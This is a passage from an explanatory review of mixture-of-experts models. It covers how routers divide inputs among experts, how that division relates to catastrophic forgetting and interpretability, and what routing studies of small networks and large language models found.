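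Specialization changes which tokens share experts, but not necessarily how many experts two tokens share on average. If each token's 8 experts are chosen at random from 64, two tokens share one on average (8 × 8/64). If instead half the text is code, and code uses only 32 of the experts while prose uses the other 32, a code token and a prose token share none. Two tokens of the same kind then share two on average, and at least one with probability 0.93. The average over all pairs is still one. It rises above one if some experts are busier than others, because two tokens are then more likely to share a busy expert.

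As long as the shared layers stay frozen, training this model on new code doesn't disturb what it learned from the old prose, so only the old code needs rehearsing. The division doesn't protect the old prose when the new data is prose on an unfamiliar subject. Old and new data also have to be well isolated in every layer. If overlaps were independent across layers, the chance of overlap in each of 16 layers would have to be at most 4.2% to keep the chance of any overlap below one half.

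### Old and new data in the same region

Even if every other condition holds, new examples can overwrite old ones that use the same part. In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such collisions are common because the router receives a single vector that combines the results of several attention heads. Each head gathers different information about a token. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues could identify the text's domain and stance, and the token's frequency and position, from the same router input. A single choice of expert cannot keep all these distinctions separate.

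They treated each combination of the four features as a separate kind of token and measured how many kinds an expert handles by

N_eff = 1 / Σ p(c)²

where p(c) is the share of the expert's old tokens that have combination c. If four combinations are equally common, N_eff is 4. It was well above 1 throughout the model. Experts with higher values also had larger increases in loss on old data after further training.

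Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem about a single update to one expert. It assumes that the update suits a few combinations and that every other combination has at least probability ρ of being harmed by at least a fixed amount. If the likely harm outweighs the possible gains, the expected rise in old loss has a lower limit that does not fall as N_eff grows. This requires ρ to be above one half, because one step cannot harm a combination by more than the largest possible gain. So the theorem assumes that most updates harm most combinations.

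Their measurements do not establish that assumption, because the gradients for different combinations were nearly perpendicular on average. Under the earlier approximation for small training steps, if two combinations have perpendicular gradients, training on one neither helps nor harms the other. Forgetting would have to come from larger steps, or from individual pairs of examples that conflict even though the averages do not. The link between N_eff and forgetting is therefore better evidence than the theorem, but it is a correlation, and experts that handle many kinds of token may also differ in other ways.

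### Can a router learn a division that prevents forgetting?

Everything so far takes the division as given. Li and colleagues asked whether a router can learn a suitable one while tasks keep arriving. They used a setting simple enough for proofs, with N tasks and M experts. Each task n has a hidden vector wₙ of d numbers, and each expert holds its own vector as an estimate. Each round, one randomly chosen task arrives with s examples, where s is smaller than d. The correct output for an example x is x · wₙ. One example is a multiple of a signal vector vₙ unique to that task, and the rest are random noise.

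The router scores each expert using all the examples together, adds a little noise to the scores, and sends the whole dataset to the expert with the highest score (top-1 routing). That expert makes the smallest change to its vector that fits the new examples exactly, and the other experts stay the same.

The router then trains on the sum of a load-balancing loss and a new term, the locality loss,

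Σ πₘ ‖wₘ(after) − wₘ(before)‖, summed over the experts m

where πₘ is the router's probability for expert m and wₘ is that expert's vector. Only the chosen expert has moved, so the loss is large when the router gave a high probability to an expert that then had to change a lot. Reducing it steers each task toward experts that already fit it well.

With a single expert, the tasks overwrite one another. After many rounds, the expected error approaches the average squared distance between the vectors of two randomly picked tasks. With many experts, the router first explores for about M/η rounds, where M is the number of experts and η is the router's learning rate. Li and colleagues conclude that the result after this phase depends on the number of experts.

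If there are more experts than tasks, each expert settles on one task. For N tasks, the number of experts has to be on the order of N ln N, because experts settle on tasks at random and some tasks would otherwise get none. After exploration, forgetting averaged over all earlier rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds so far. If exploration takes 100 rounds, average forgetting after 1,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it was when exploration ended. Rounds without forgetting lower the average, which does not imply that experts recover what they lost during exploration.

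If there are more tasks than experts, but fewer clusters of similar tasks than experts, each expert specializes in a cluster. Some forgetting continues, and the amount depends on how far apart the tasks in a cluster are.

Li and colleagues' proof has a gap. It states without proof that an expert stops changing when its next task is the same as its last, but each round has new examples, which can change the expert again. In their simulations, the vectors have ten numbers and each round has six examples, too few to determine all ten, so the next six will usually change the expert. The main conclusion probably still holds, because each new fit to the same task moves the expert closer to that task's vector or leaves it equally far away, and so does not cause forgetting. But the analysis of the router also relies on the faulty statement and would need a new argument.

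### Why the router has to stop learning

In this setting, load balancing helps divide the tasks among the experts but eventually undoes that division. Each time an expert receives a task, the balancing loss lowers its score and raises the scores of the others. Li and colleagues derive how the gaps between scores change, using σ₀, which measures how much the tasks differ. At first, the scores of experts for different tasks are about σ₀^0.75 apart, while the router's noise is about σ₀^1.25. With σ₀ = 0.4, as in the simulations, and ignoring constant factors, the gap is 0.50 and the noise 0.32, so the router usually picks the right expert. Later the gap shrinks to about σ₀^1.75, or 0.20. This is smaller than the noise, which can then send tasks to the wrong experts.

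They therefore stop training the router once every expert's score is within a set distance of a chosen expert's score. After that, the noise only affects the choice between experts for the same task, which also spreads the load. Experiments on language models would be needed to show whether freezing the router helps them.

In the theory, adding more experts than required does not help. It lengthens exploration, during which experts receive unrelated tasks and overwrite what they have learned. Extra experts also do not remove forgetting within a cluster, because the router cannot distinguish between the cluster's tasks.

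The simulations fit this account. Li and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with six tasks in three clusters. In runs where they stopped training the router, forgetting and error rose at first and then fell almost to zero with 5, 10 or 20 experts. Both kept fluctuating widely when router training continued. The model with 20 experts took longer to settle than the one with 10 and performed no better.

They also tested image networks on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 for 350 rounds and Tiny ImageNet for 300. In each round, the data came from one of six kinds of picture, such as telephones or bees. Average accuracy over the course of training was as follows.

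| Experts | Router training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 17.1% | 17.4% |
| 8 | stopped | 25.5% | 37.6% |
| 8 | continued | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| 10 | stopped | 32.9% | 28.3% |
| 10 | continued | 9.1% | 10.3% |

Stopping the router made a large difference on both collections. When the router was not stopped, the divided networks did worse than a single network. Adding two experts raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 but lowered it on Tiny ImageNet. All the accuracies are low. With six equally common kinds of picture, a network that always gave the same answer would be right 16.7% of the time, so the single network had retained almost nothing.

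### The assumptions that do the work

Each round brings a single task and sends all its data to one expert, so only that expert is updated. But in a language model, a batch of text mixes many subjects, and each token uses several experts in every layer. Li and colleagues discuss top-k routing, which sends each input to several experts, but prove nothing about it. They suggest that it might reduce forgetting, because each expert could serve a smaller cluster of tasks, but might also prevent similar tasks from helping each other.

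The router can tell the tasks apart because their signals are distinct. In the proof, the noise in the other examples adds little to an expert's score, so the score depends almost entirely on the signal. The router therefore needs to compute only one weighted sum per expert to separate the tasks. If two tasks had the same signal but different correct answers, the router would send both to the same experts, and training on each task would overwrite what the experts had learned from the other. The theorem thus shows that a router can find a division already plain in its inputs.

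The tasks also come from a fixed pool and keep returning. In the CIFAR-100 test, each kind of picture came up about 58 times, so old material was rehearsed regularly without a replay store. Further training of a finished model usually brings material that was not in the pool, and the old data does not return unless someone replays it. If a new task arrived after the router had stopped learning, the router would send it to whichever expert scored highest, and training on it would overwrite what that expert had learned. Li and colleagues have no result for this case.

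### Isolation without understanding

These results hold whether or not a person can recognize what the inputs in a region have in common. Suppose a network assigns each sentence to one of 16 parts by adding up the numerical codes of its letters and taking the remainder after division by 16. This routing is hard and fixed. If each part is also a complete network with its own parameters, updating one part doesn't change the outputs for sentences in the other 15 regions. But the sentences in a region have nothing in common that would help anyone understand the part that handles them.

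A network can also forget even when its regions are easy to name. One part might handle French and another German, but training on new French text can make the network worse at German if the parts are softly blended or share a layer that is still being trained.

The arbitrary division also has a practical drawback, because new French sentences would fall in all 16 regions and the trainer would have to rehearse examples from every one. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991), a companion to the vowel study, recommended separate experts under a suitable condition, that the training cases are known to divide naturally into distinct subtasks.

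## Small experiments in which the right division is known or fixed

Researchers who generate their own data know which inputs belong together, so they can check whether a network's parts match that grouping. In other experiments, they fix the division before training to test how well separate parts remember what they learned earlier, without the boundaries moving during training. Both kinds of experiment use networks far smaller than a language model.

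### Gates that never move

Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), in *Gated Linear Networks*, tested a network that divides its inputs along random boundaries. Each neuron estimates the probability of a yes-or-no answer, for example whether an image shows a 3. The neuron has many weight vectors, and a gate selects one of them for each input. The gate consists of m flat boundaries, and the input lies on one side or the other of each, so there are 2^m combinations, each with its own weight vector. The neuron's output is

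p = sigmoid(w[c(z)] · logit(q))

where z is the input to the whole network, c(z) is the combination of sides on which z lies, and q lists the probabilities from the previous layer. The function logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) reverses the sigmoid.

Each neuron learns by comparing its own output p with the correct answer t, which is 0 or 1, whereas ordinary training passes errors backward through all the layers. The neuron adds −η(p − t) logit(q) to the selected weight vector, where η is the step size and q is the vector of input probabilities, and leaves its other weight vectors unchanged. Suppose a neuron receives the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and both selected weights are 0.5. Its output is 0.67. If t is 1 and η is 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.546 and the second stays the same, because logit(0.5) is zero.

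Two inputs therefore share weights in a neuron only if they lie on the same side of all its boundaries. If a neuron has six random boundaries through the origin, two perpendicular inputs fall on the same side of all six with probability 1/2⁶, or 1.6%, while two inputs 30 degrees apart do so with probability 33%. In a layer of 100 such neurons, perpendicular inputs would share weights in one or two neurons on average, so they are strongly but not completely isolated from each other.

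Random gates need not limit what such a network can learn. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017), which introduced the design, proved that a large enough network with suitable gates will learn any continuous density function to any desired accuracy. The theorem covers learning but not retention, which needs a separate test.

Veness and colleagues trained a gated network and a dense network on eight tasks in sequence, each using the MNIST digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. They replayed no old images and gave the gated network no signal when the task changed. They trained the dense network with and without elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks and requires the task boundaries as input. With one pass through each task's data, the gated network learned new tasks better and retained old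 ones better than the dense network with consolidation. With ten passes, the dense network with consolidation did better. The dense network without consolidation was far behind.

The networks had equal numbers of neurons, but each neuron in the gated network had six boundaries and therefore 64 weight vectors. This gave the gated network about 52 million weights, against about one million in the dense network, and the extra weights may explain some of the retention. Rearranging all the pixels also makes the tasks look very different from one another, which helps random gates separate them, much as distinct signals helped the router of Li and colleagues.

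Veness and colleagues also argued that the predictions are easy to interpret. Because logit cancels the sigmoid between layers, the whole network reduces, for a given input, to

p = sigmoid(W_L(z) … W₁(z) logit(p₀))

where p₀ is the input rescaled to probabilities and W₁(z) to W_L(z) are the weights that the gates select in each of the L layers. The product of these matrices is a single list with one weight per pixel. Plotted as images, the lists for networks trained on MNIST for one pass showed recognizable digit shapes.

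Such a list describes the prediction for one image exactly, apart from limits that keep probabilities away from 0 and 1, but it does not describe a region that a person could name. Each plot came from a network of 76 neurons with four boundaries each, and crossing any of the 304 boundaries changes a neuron's weights. Dense networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also reduce to a linear function around almost every input. Veness and colleagues did not test whether people could use the plots to predict the network's errors.

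### Letting only the nearest neurons learn

Random boundaries don't depend on where the data lie. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) let the neurons move toward the data first. They adapted a model of how the brain might store patterns, in which each neuron has an address in the input space and helps store only patterns near that address.

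Their network has one hidden layer. It scales every input and every neuron's weight vector to length one, so a neuron's activity measures how closely its weights match the input's direction. Only the k most active neurons stay on, and the network subtracts the next-highest activity from theirs. If k is 2 and four neurons have activities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the results are 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, and training on that input changes only the first two neurons. All neurons are active at the start of training, and k falls gradually so that no neuron's weights are left far from the data.

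Two inputs that each activated 10 of 10,000 neurons at random would share at least one neuron about 1% of the time, compared with 68% for two inputs that each activated 8 of 64 experts at random.

The main test trained each network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, with 2,000 passes through each pair and no replay, then required it to choose among all ten. The table gives final accuracy for networks with 10,000 neurons on this test and on two similar ones, which split CIFAR-100 into 50 parts and MNIST into five. Memory aware synapses is another method that penalizes changes to important weights. The fixed-address network, modeled on part of a fruit fly's brain, keeps its neurons' addresses at their random starting values.

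| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse distributed memory | 71% | 43% | 53% |
| Fixed-address network | 82% | 58% | 91% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65% | 16% | 67% |
| Memory aware synapses | 67% | 40% | 58% |
| Sparse distributed memory with consolidation | 86% | 51% | 86% |
| All classes trained together | 93% | 72% | 99% |

An ordinary dense network scored 21% on CIFAR-10, about what it would get by recognizing only the last two classes. Limiting which neurons learn clearly helps, but the advantage over the penalty methods is small on CIFAR-10 and disappears on MNIST at this size. Fixed addresses did better than learned ones on all three tests. That fits the argument that moving boundaries cause forgetting, although the fixed-address network also had sparser weights and trained for only one pass per task. With 1,000 neurons, fixed and learned addresses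 tied at 70% on CIFAR-10.

Bricken and colleagues then removed parts of the design from a network with 1,000 neurons, which scored 63% when complete. Without the scaling to length one, accuracy fell to 20%, because a few neurons with large weights were among the most active for every task and were overwritten each time. Using few neurons per input therefore does not prevent forgetting if the same few are active for every task. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, a training algorithm that uses momentum, lowered accuracy to 23%. Momentum changes neurons while they are inactive and can make their updates far too large when they become active again.

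They also counted how often each neuron was active for each class and computed the entropy of that distribution, then averaged across neurons with more weight on the busier ones. The average was 0.99 for their network, 1.48 for a network that only kept the most active neurons on, and 2.25 for a dense one. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to 2.7, 4.4 and 9.5 equally common classes per neuron. The three networks scored 54%, 29% and 21% in this comparison, so retention was better in the networks whose neurons were active for fewer classes. When they trained on raw pixels, the weights of some neurons looked like a bird, a frog or a deer. The same design helped both retention and inspection in these experiments, but the images were small and the network had a single hidden layer.

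The main tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also depended on a frozen network that turned each image into 256 numbers. When Bricken and colleagues trained that network together with the memory layer, many neurons stopped activating for good and the system forgot earlier classes. They suspect that the layer's inputs kept moving away from the neurons. Similarly, hidden states can cross a router's boundaries while earlier layers are still training.

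### Whether training finds the right division

So far the division only had to keep tasks apart. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, asked whether training gives each part a distinct job when the data contain distinct jobs. In their simplest data, each example has two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that says which rule applies. The correct output is

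y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

If rule 1 is 2x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 is x₁ − 3x₂, the correct output for the input (1, 1) is 3 under rule 1 and −2 under rule 2. There were 2 to 32 rules, and each divided network had as many modules (separate sub-networks) as rules.

Mittal and colleagues compared four designs of similar size. The first was an undivided network. The second and third blended the outputs of all their modules using learned weights, which depended on the whole input in the second and only on the rule label in the third. The fourth assigned one module to each rule. They trained about 20,000 models, including versions built from attention and from recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

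The networks with assigned modules performed best most often, and their advantage was largest with many rules. Networks with learned blending usually beat the undivided network, but only slightly. With few rules, the undivided network often did as well or better. A correct division thus helps accuracy, but training did not reliably find it.

Mittal and colleagues measured one way in which it fails, collapse, by

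C = 1 − R min p(m)

where R is the number of modules and p(m) is module m's average share of the blend. C is 0 if all modules contribute equally and 1 if some module is never used. With four modules, the least used of which has a 10% share, C is 0.6. Collapse grew with the number of rules, and so did the mixing of several modules within one rule. Both problems persisted even when the blending weights depended on nothing but the rule label, which left no irrelevant information to distract the router.

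The modules also received the label, so a single module could learn two rules, and the loss did not penalize this. Mittal and colleagues used none of the aids in the theory by Li and colleagues (noise, load balancing and the locality loss), did not tune their settings, and tested only soft routing. Their results are a reason for caution about relying on the prediction loss alone, but they are not evidence of how a balanced top-k router would divide language.

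Even modules that receive different inputs may not take on different functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network of two recurrent modules with 100 neurons each and gave each module its own image of a digit. The network had to report one digit if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognize its own digit and would need only one more bit, whether the other digit was odd or even.

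They varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules and tested what each module had learned. In one test, they froze the network and retrained a small output layer to read each digit from one module. They scored specialization as

S = (own − other) / (own + other)

where "own" and "other" are the accuracies for the module's own digit and for the other module's. Accuracies of 90% and 60%, for example, give S = 0.2. A second measure compared the module's activity across images that shared a digit, and a third looked for the weights most useful for each digit. On the first two, specialization began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the third it rose earlier, but not substantially until p was about 0.11.

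The later study *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) found that modules of 25 neurons specialized only weakly, even at connection levels that the usual measure of network structure rates as very modular. Modules did not specialize when the digits were correlated, because knowing one digit then revealed much about the other. They specialized more when they were smaller and had fewer connections. When both modules received both digits, they specialized less, and mainly when each module was too small to recognize both digits on its own.

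That last arrangement is the closest to an MoE layer, where any expert could in principle receive any token. It suggests that experts with spare capacity are less likely to divide the work. The comparison is loose, because both modules ran on every input and no router chose between them. Experts in the same layer also have no direct connections to each other, although they influence experts in later layers. Modules that are separate in a network diagram don't necessarily do separate jobs.

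### How many features an expert represents cleanly

Even an expert with its own job may be hard to interpret internally. Networks often store more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, which is called superposition. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to one.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied superposition in toy networks whose features they chose themselves. Each input was a list of features, most of them usually zero. The network compressed the list into fewer numbers and then tried to reconstruct it. In an expert, feature i has a weight vector wᵢ, and its share of a hidden dimension is

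Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a direction to itself has D = 1. Two equally strong features that point in opposite directions along one dimension each have D = 1/2. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic when it overlaps little with others, even if it is spread over several neurons, so their results don't establish that single neurons are readable.

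With 20 features and six hidden dimensions, a dense network represented ten features and an MoE network with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Features in different experts could not interfere, because only one expert ran at a time. In a larger comparison, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total, networks with more experts had less superposition.

The three MoE networks in that comparison had 4, 10 and 20 experts, but they also differed in the number of active experts (1, 2 and 5) and the dimensions in each expert (5, 2 and 1). The trend could come from any of these differences. The measure also divides by the number of active experts. If it weights experts by their average share of the blend, as the paper describes, that division by itself lowers the scores of the networks with more active experts. The reduction in superposition came with less accurate reconstruction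 than in the dense network at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

In a further experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues counted clean features in two sets of 100 networks. One set started from ordinary random values, and in the other the router started with ten of the 100 features assigned to each expert. Every network had ten experts with ten hidden dimensions each, and one expert ran per input.

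| Features represented cleanly | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 9 |

An expert could have represented ten features cleanly, but on average it represented only 0.7 with a random start and 1.0 with an assigned one. The clean features tended to be those that counted most in the loss. When all features counted equally, experts represented all of them in superposition, although the features first assigned to an expert overlapped somewhat less than the rest.

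An expert that represented a feature cleanly also did not always handle it alone. With a random start, the router sent an expert with one clean feature 67% of the inputs containing only that feature, but 18% of those that also contained others. The average expert received about 10%. An assigned start raised the figures to 100% and 24%. Someone who edited only the expert with the clean feature would therefore miss most inputs that contain it.

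All of these counts come from networks with one active expert. In such a network, an input containing only one feature goes to the same expert however strong the feature is, so the feature can be said to belong to that expert. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that this definition may fail when several experts are active at once, as in most language models. In full-size models, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that single neurons inside experts often track one concept, while *RouterInterp* (2026) found that the features tied to a whole expert often span unrelated concepts.

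### Experts and human categories

A network may also find a useful division that differs from the one people would choose. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a network to compress and redraw 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. A shared encoder turned each sketch into 32 numbers, which a router used to choose one of several small decoders, the experts, to redraw it. The researchers trained one version in which the router learned its own way to assign sketches to experts, and another in which it learned to send each category to a separate expert.

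The learned assignment gave a lower reconstruction error (15.7 with about seven experts) than assignment by category (16.6 with five experts), though it still had a correlation of 0.80 with the categories. Some cats that looked like faces went to an expert that mostly drew faces. With 23 active experts, separate experts handled horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils. A person can recognize these groups, but only by looking at the sketches after training, because the original labels do not mention angle or style.

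Nikolic and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could predict a sketch's expert from the 32 numbers with 93.4% accuracy, but could predict its category with only 85.1% accuracy. They took this as a sign that the experts follow the natural structure of the data better than the categories do. But the router chooses an expert using those same 32 numbers, so its choices should be easier to predict from them than labels that people supplied. About half of the experts stayed unused, despite a load-balancing term.

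Narrow regions did lower the experts' error. A single decoder trained on all five categories had an error of 24.0, while decoders trained on one category each, with the same total number of sketches, averaged 18.4. Using too many experts raised the error again because each had fewer sketches to learn from. These are small drawings with strong visual differences, and Nikolic and colleagues did not ask people to predict which expert would handle a new sketch. Their groups also make editing by category harder, because changing how the network draws cats would require altering several decoders, including one that draws faces.

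## Which inputs reach which expert in trained language models

Unlike the data in the small experiments, ordinary text has no known correct division, so researchers run texts of known origin through trained language models and record which experts the router picks for each token. If the kind of text made no difference, an expert that receives a quarter of all tokens would receive a quarter of the tokens from code, from novels and from medical abstracts, so unequal shares are a sign of specialization.

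### Topics, tokens and languages

Analyses from 2024 differ on what experts specialize in. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialized in subjects such as mathematics and biology. Their model, Mixtral, has 32 layers with eight experts each, and each layer uses two experts per token. In the first, middle and last layers, the model sent tokens from physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers to the experts in very similar proportions. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems. The form of the text had a clearer effect. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and the word "self" in Python often did.

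Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, also found little specialization by type of text in a model with 32 experts per layer. One expert received slightly more code than the others, and another slightly more text from books. Code in four programming languages went to much the same experts, but routing differed among human languages. Simplified and Traditional Chinese went especially often to the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean to another.

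Routing patterns were strongest for individual tokens. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most common tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". Xue and colleagues concluded that the router chose experts by the token's identity and that context had little effect.

Routing by token can look like routing by topic. Suppose an expert receives every line break and equals sign and nothing else. If these make up 12% of the tokens in code and 4% in novels, the expert receives three times as large a share of code as of novels, even though topic has no effect on the routing. Xue and colleagues found that an expert that received extra code and mathematics was handling "=" and line breaks, which are common in both. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to compare where the same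 token is sent in different kinds of text.

In the third analysis, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024, *OLMoE*) trained a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. Texts from different domains used markedly different sets of experts.

Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Xue and colleagues found routing by token in DeepSeek-MoE, a model trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. They suspected that Mixtral's experts began as copies of a finished dense model's feedforward layers, which would leave the experts similar to one another. The type of router can matter too. *ReMoE* (2024) compares small models with eight experts per layer. With a standard top-k router, most experts received similar shares of every domain. With a router that runs every expert whose score is positive, one expert in a middle layer received more than half the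 tokens from scientific papers, code and a programming forum.

Routing settled early in both OpenMoE and OLMoE. Xue and colleagues compared versions of OpenMoE saved at different points in training and found that the tokens they checked kept almost the same experts, even after the share of code in the training data was cut from 52% to 20%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how many of a saved OLMoE version's expert choices matched those of the final model on the same text. With eight of 64 experts chosen for each token, random choices would match 12.5% of the time, but the match was up to 80% after 40% of training. This is encouraging for keeping old knowledge, since shifting boundaries between experts' regions are one cause of forgetting. But even with an 80% match, one or two of a token's eight experts still differ in each layer.

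### Similar hidden states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, traced specialization to the router's simple form. Multiplying a hidden state h by the router's matrix P, which has one row per expert, is a linear operation, so the difference between two tokens' scores depends only on the difference between their hidden states. Wang and colleagues put a limit on it:

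‖P hᵢ − P hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

Bars around a vector denote its length. Π keeps only the main directions of the hidden states, those that account for most of their squared length, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along the main directions. Two tokens' scores can differ by at most their distance along the main directions times this factor, plus a remainder that is small if the hidden states have little content outside those directions.

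Suppose the stretch is 2, two tokens' hidden states are 0.1 apart, and the remainder is zero. Their lists of scores are then at most 0.2 apart, so the gap between any two experts' scores can differ between the tokens by at most 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28. If one token's lowest-scoring chosen expert is more than 0.28 ahead of its highest-scoring rejected expert, both tokens get the same experts, but with a smaller lead they may get different ones.

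So the limit applies to scores, and the choice of experts can still change when two scores are close. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they kept only the 1,200 main directions of hidden states with 2,048 numbers. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

The researchers tested the relationship in the middle layers of five models, comparing all pairs of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores in every model. Tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. The paper's summary calls similarity of hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar use of experts, but these results support only sufficiency, because dissimilar inputs can also share an expert.

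Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in whole texts. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones, those with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states and used less similar experts, which accounts for the differences between domains in models like OLMoE. A router can produce these differences without being trained to recognize mathematics, because even one with random weights would tend to keep similar hidden states together, much as the random gates of Veness and colleagues did with similar images.

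### Load balancing and the standing committee

Load balancing changes which similarities affect the route. Wang and colleagues wrote each hidden state as μ + ξᵢ, where μ is a part common to all tokens and ξᵢ is what distinguishes token i. They then considered a router trained only to minimize

‖(1/N) Σ softmax(P(μ + ξᵢ)) − 1/E‖²

where N is the number of tokens, E is the number of experts, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. This loss is zero when every expert has the same average weight. For small scores, they proved that a router close to the minimum must satisfy

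Pμ ≈ c (1, 1, …, 1)

so the common part adds the same number c to every expert's score and has no effect on the ranking. If it instead added 2 to one expert's score and nothing to the others, that expert would have an advantage on every token, and the balancing loss would push the advantage back down.

The result suggests how balancing can erase specialization by topic. If a batch contains only code, the features that mark text as code belong to the common part, so the balancing loss pushes the router to ignore them. The router can use those features when the batch also contains recipes and news, because they then help distinguish tokens. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier findings that models balanced over very small batches lost their specialization by topic, but they did not train models to test it.

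Their evidence from existing models is consistent with this but not decisive. In the deeper layers of GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with a balancing loss, hidden states grew more alike while the router's scores stayed varied, because the router gave little weight to the direction these states shared. The routers in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, two models trained without such a loss, did not suppress the shared direction. But both models also used a different training algorithm, which in at least one of them seems to have kept hidden states from growing alike.

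Training also optimizes for predicting text, so balancing only partly removes the common part's influence. This may explain why several studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that a small group of experts took most of the routing weight in every domain, while the use of some other experts varied by domain. One of these studies, *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), calls the group a "standing committee" in its title. Wang and colleagues suggest that these experts respond to what the texts share, such as syntax. They also note that the studies used short test questions, mostly under 200 tokens.

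Like a shared expert, a standing committee is poorly suited to isolated changes. Less frequently used experts are better candidates, but they contribute less to the output.

### The effect of context

Context hardly affected which experts a token reached in OpenMoE, but it matters more in later models. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming, and compared the experts it reached in GPT-OSS-20B. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token phrase placed in everyday and medical contexts showed the same pattern. Two examples are a small sample, but attention makes such a pattern likely.

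*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports a related pattern for different tokens that follow the same opening code. It measures overlap as the number of experts that two tokens share divided by the number that either uses. The overlap was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.22 in layer 14, which was 14 times the value for random choices. In the middle of the network, different tokens that followed the same text therefore shared more experts than random routing would produce. Mixtral's routing records had suggested this in 2024. In its middle layer, 24% to 28% of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before them, compared with 12.5% for random routing and about 14% in the first layer.

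Wang and colleagues blame OpenMoE's result on too little training. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality* suggests instead that Xue and colleagues got this result because they did not separate the layers, since they drew their plots from one layer. But Xue and colleagues also reported no significant differences between layers, so the choice of layer may not fully explain the result.

Wang and colleagues tested whether texts about the same problem use the same experts, as they might if context matters. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics contest and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. Two solutions to the same problem written by different models shared about 60% of these experts, as did two solutions to different problems written by the same model. Repeated solutions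 to one problem by one model overlapped much more.

The 60% figure is hard to judge by itself. If a text used all experts equally, covering 80% of its routing would take 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. The comparison is more informative than the figure itself because it suggests that the writer's habits affected routing about as much as the problem did. However, all the texts were solutions to contest problems, so the test does not rule out larger differences between mathematics and a subject such as cooking.

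Recording routing only while a model reads a prompt can also be misleading. In late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon were routed to nearly identical experts during reading, but to different ones once the model started to write its answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers were already preparing the model's standard opening words, which hardly depend on the question. A comparable model without GPT-OSS-20B's fixed style of reasoning did not show the effect. Finding out which experts a model uses for a subject therefore requires recording routing during the answer as well.

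### One domain per expert, or many fragments

Even where experts differ between domains, the inputs of a single expert may not form one domain. Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde distinguish two hypotheses about how these are grouped. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert handles related ones, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, named by analogy with superposition in neurons, it handles unrelated ones.

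Lasy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the fragments. This auxiliary network learns to represent each hidden state as a short list of active features, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. For GPT-OSS-20B, 64 or 128 of the 131,072 features were active for each token. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can name, and a language model can label it from the texts that activate it most.

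They then looked for the features that bring tokens to a given expert, using the margin

mᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) − τᵢ(x)

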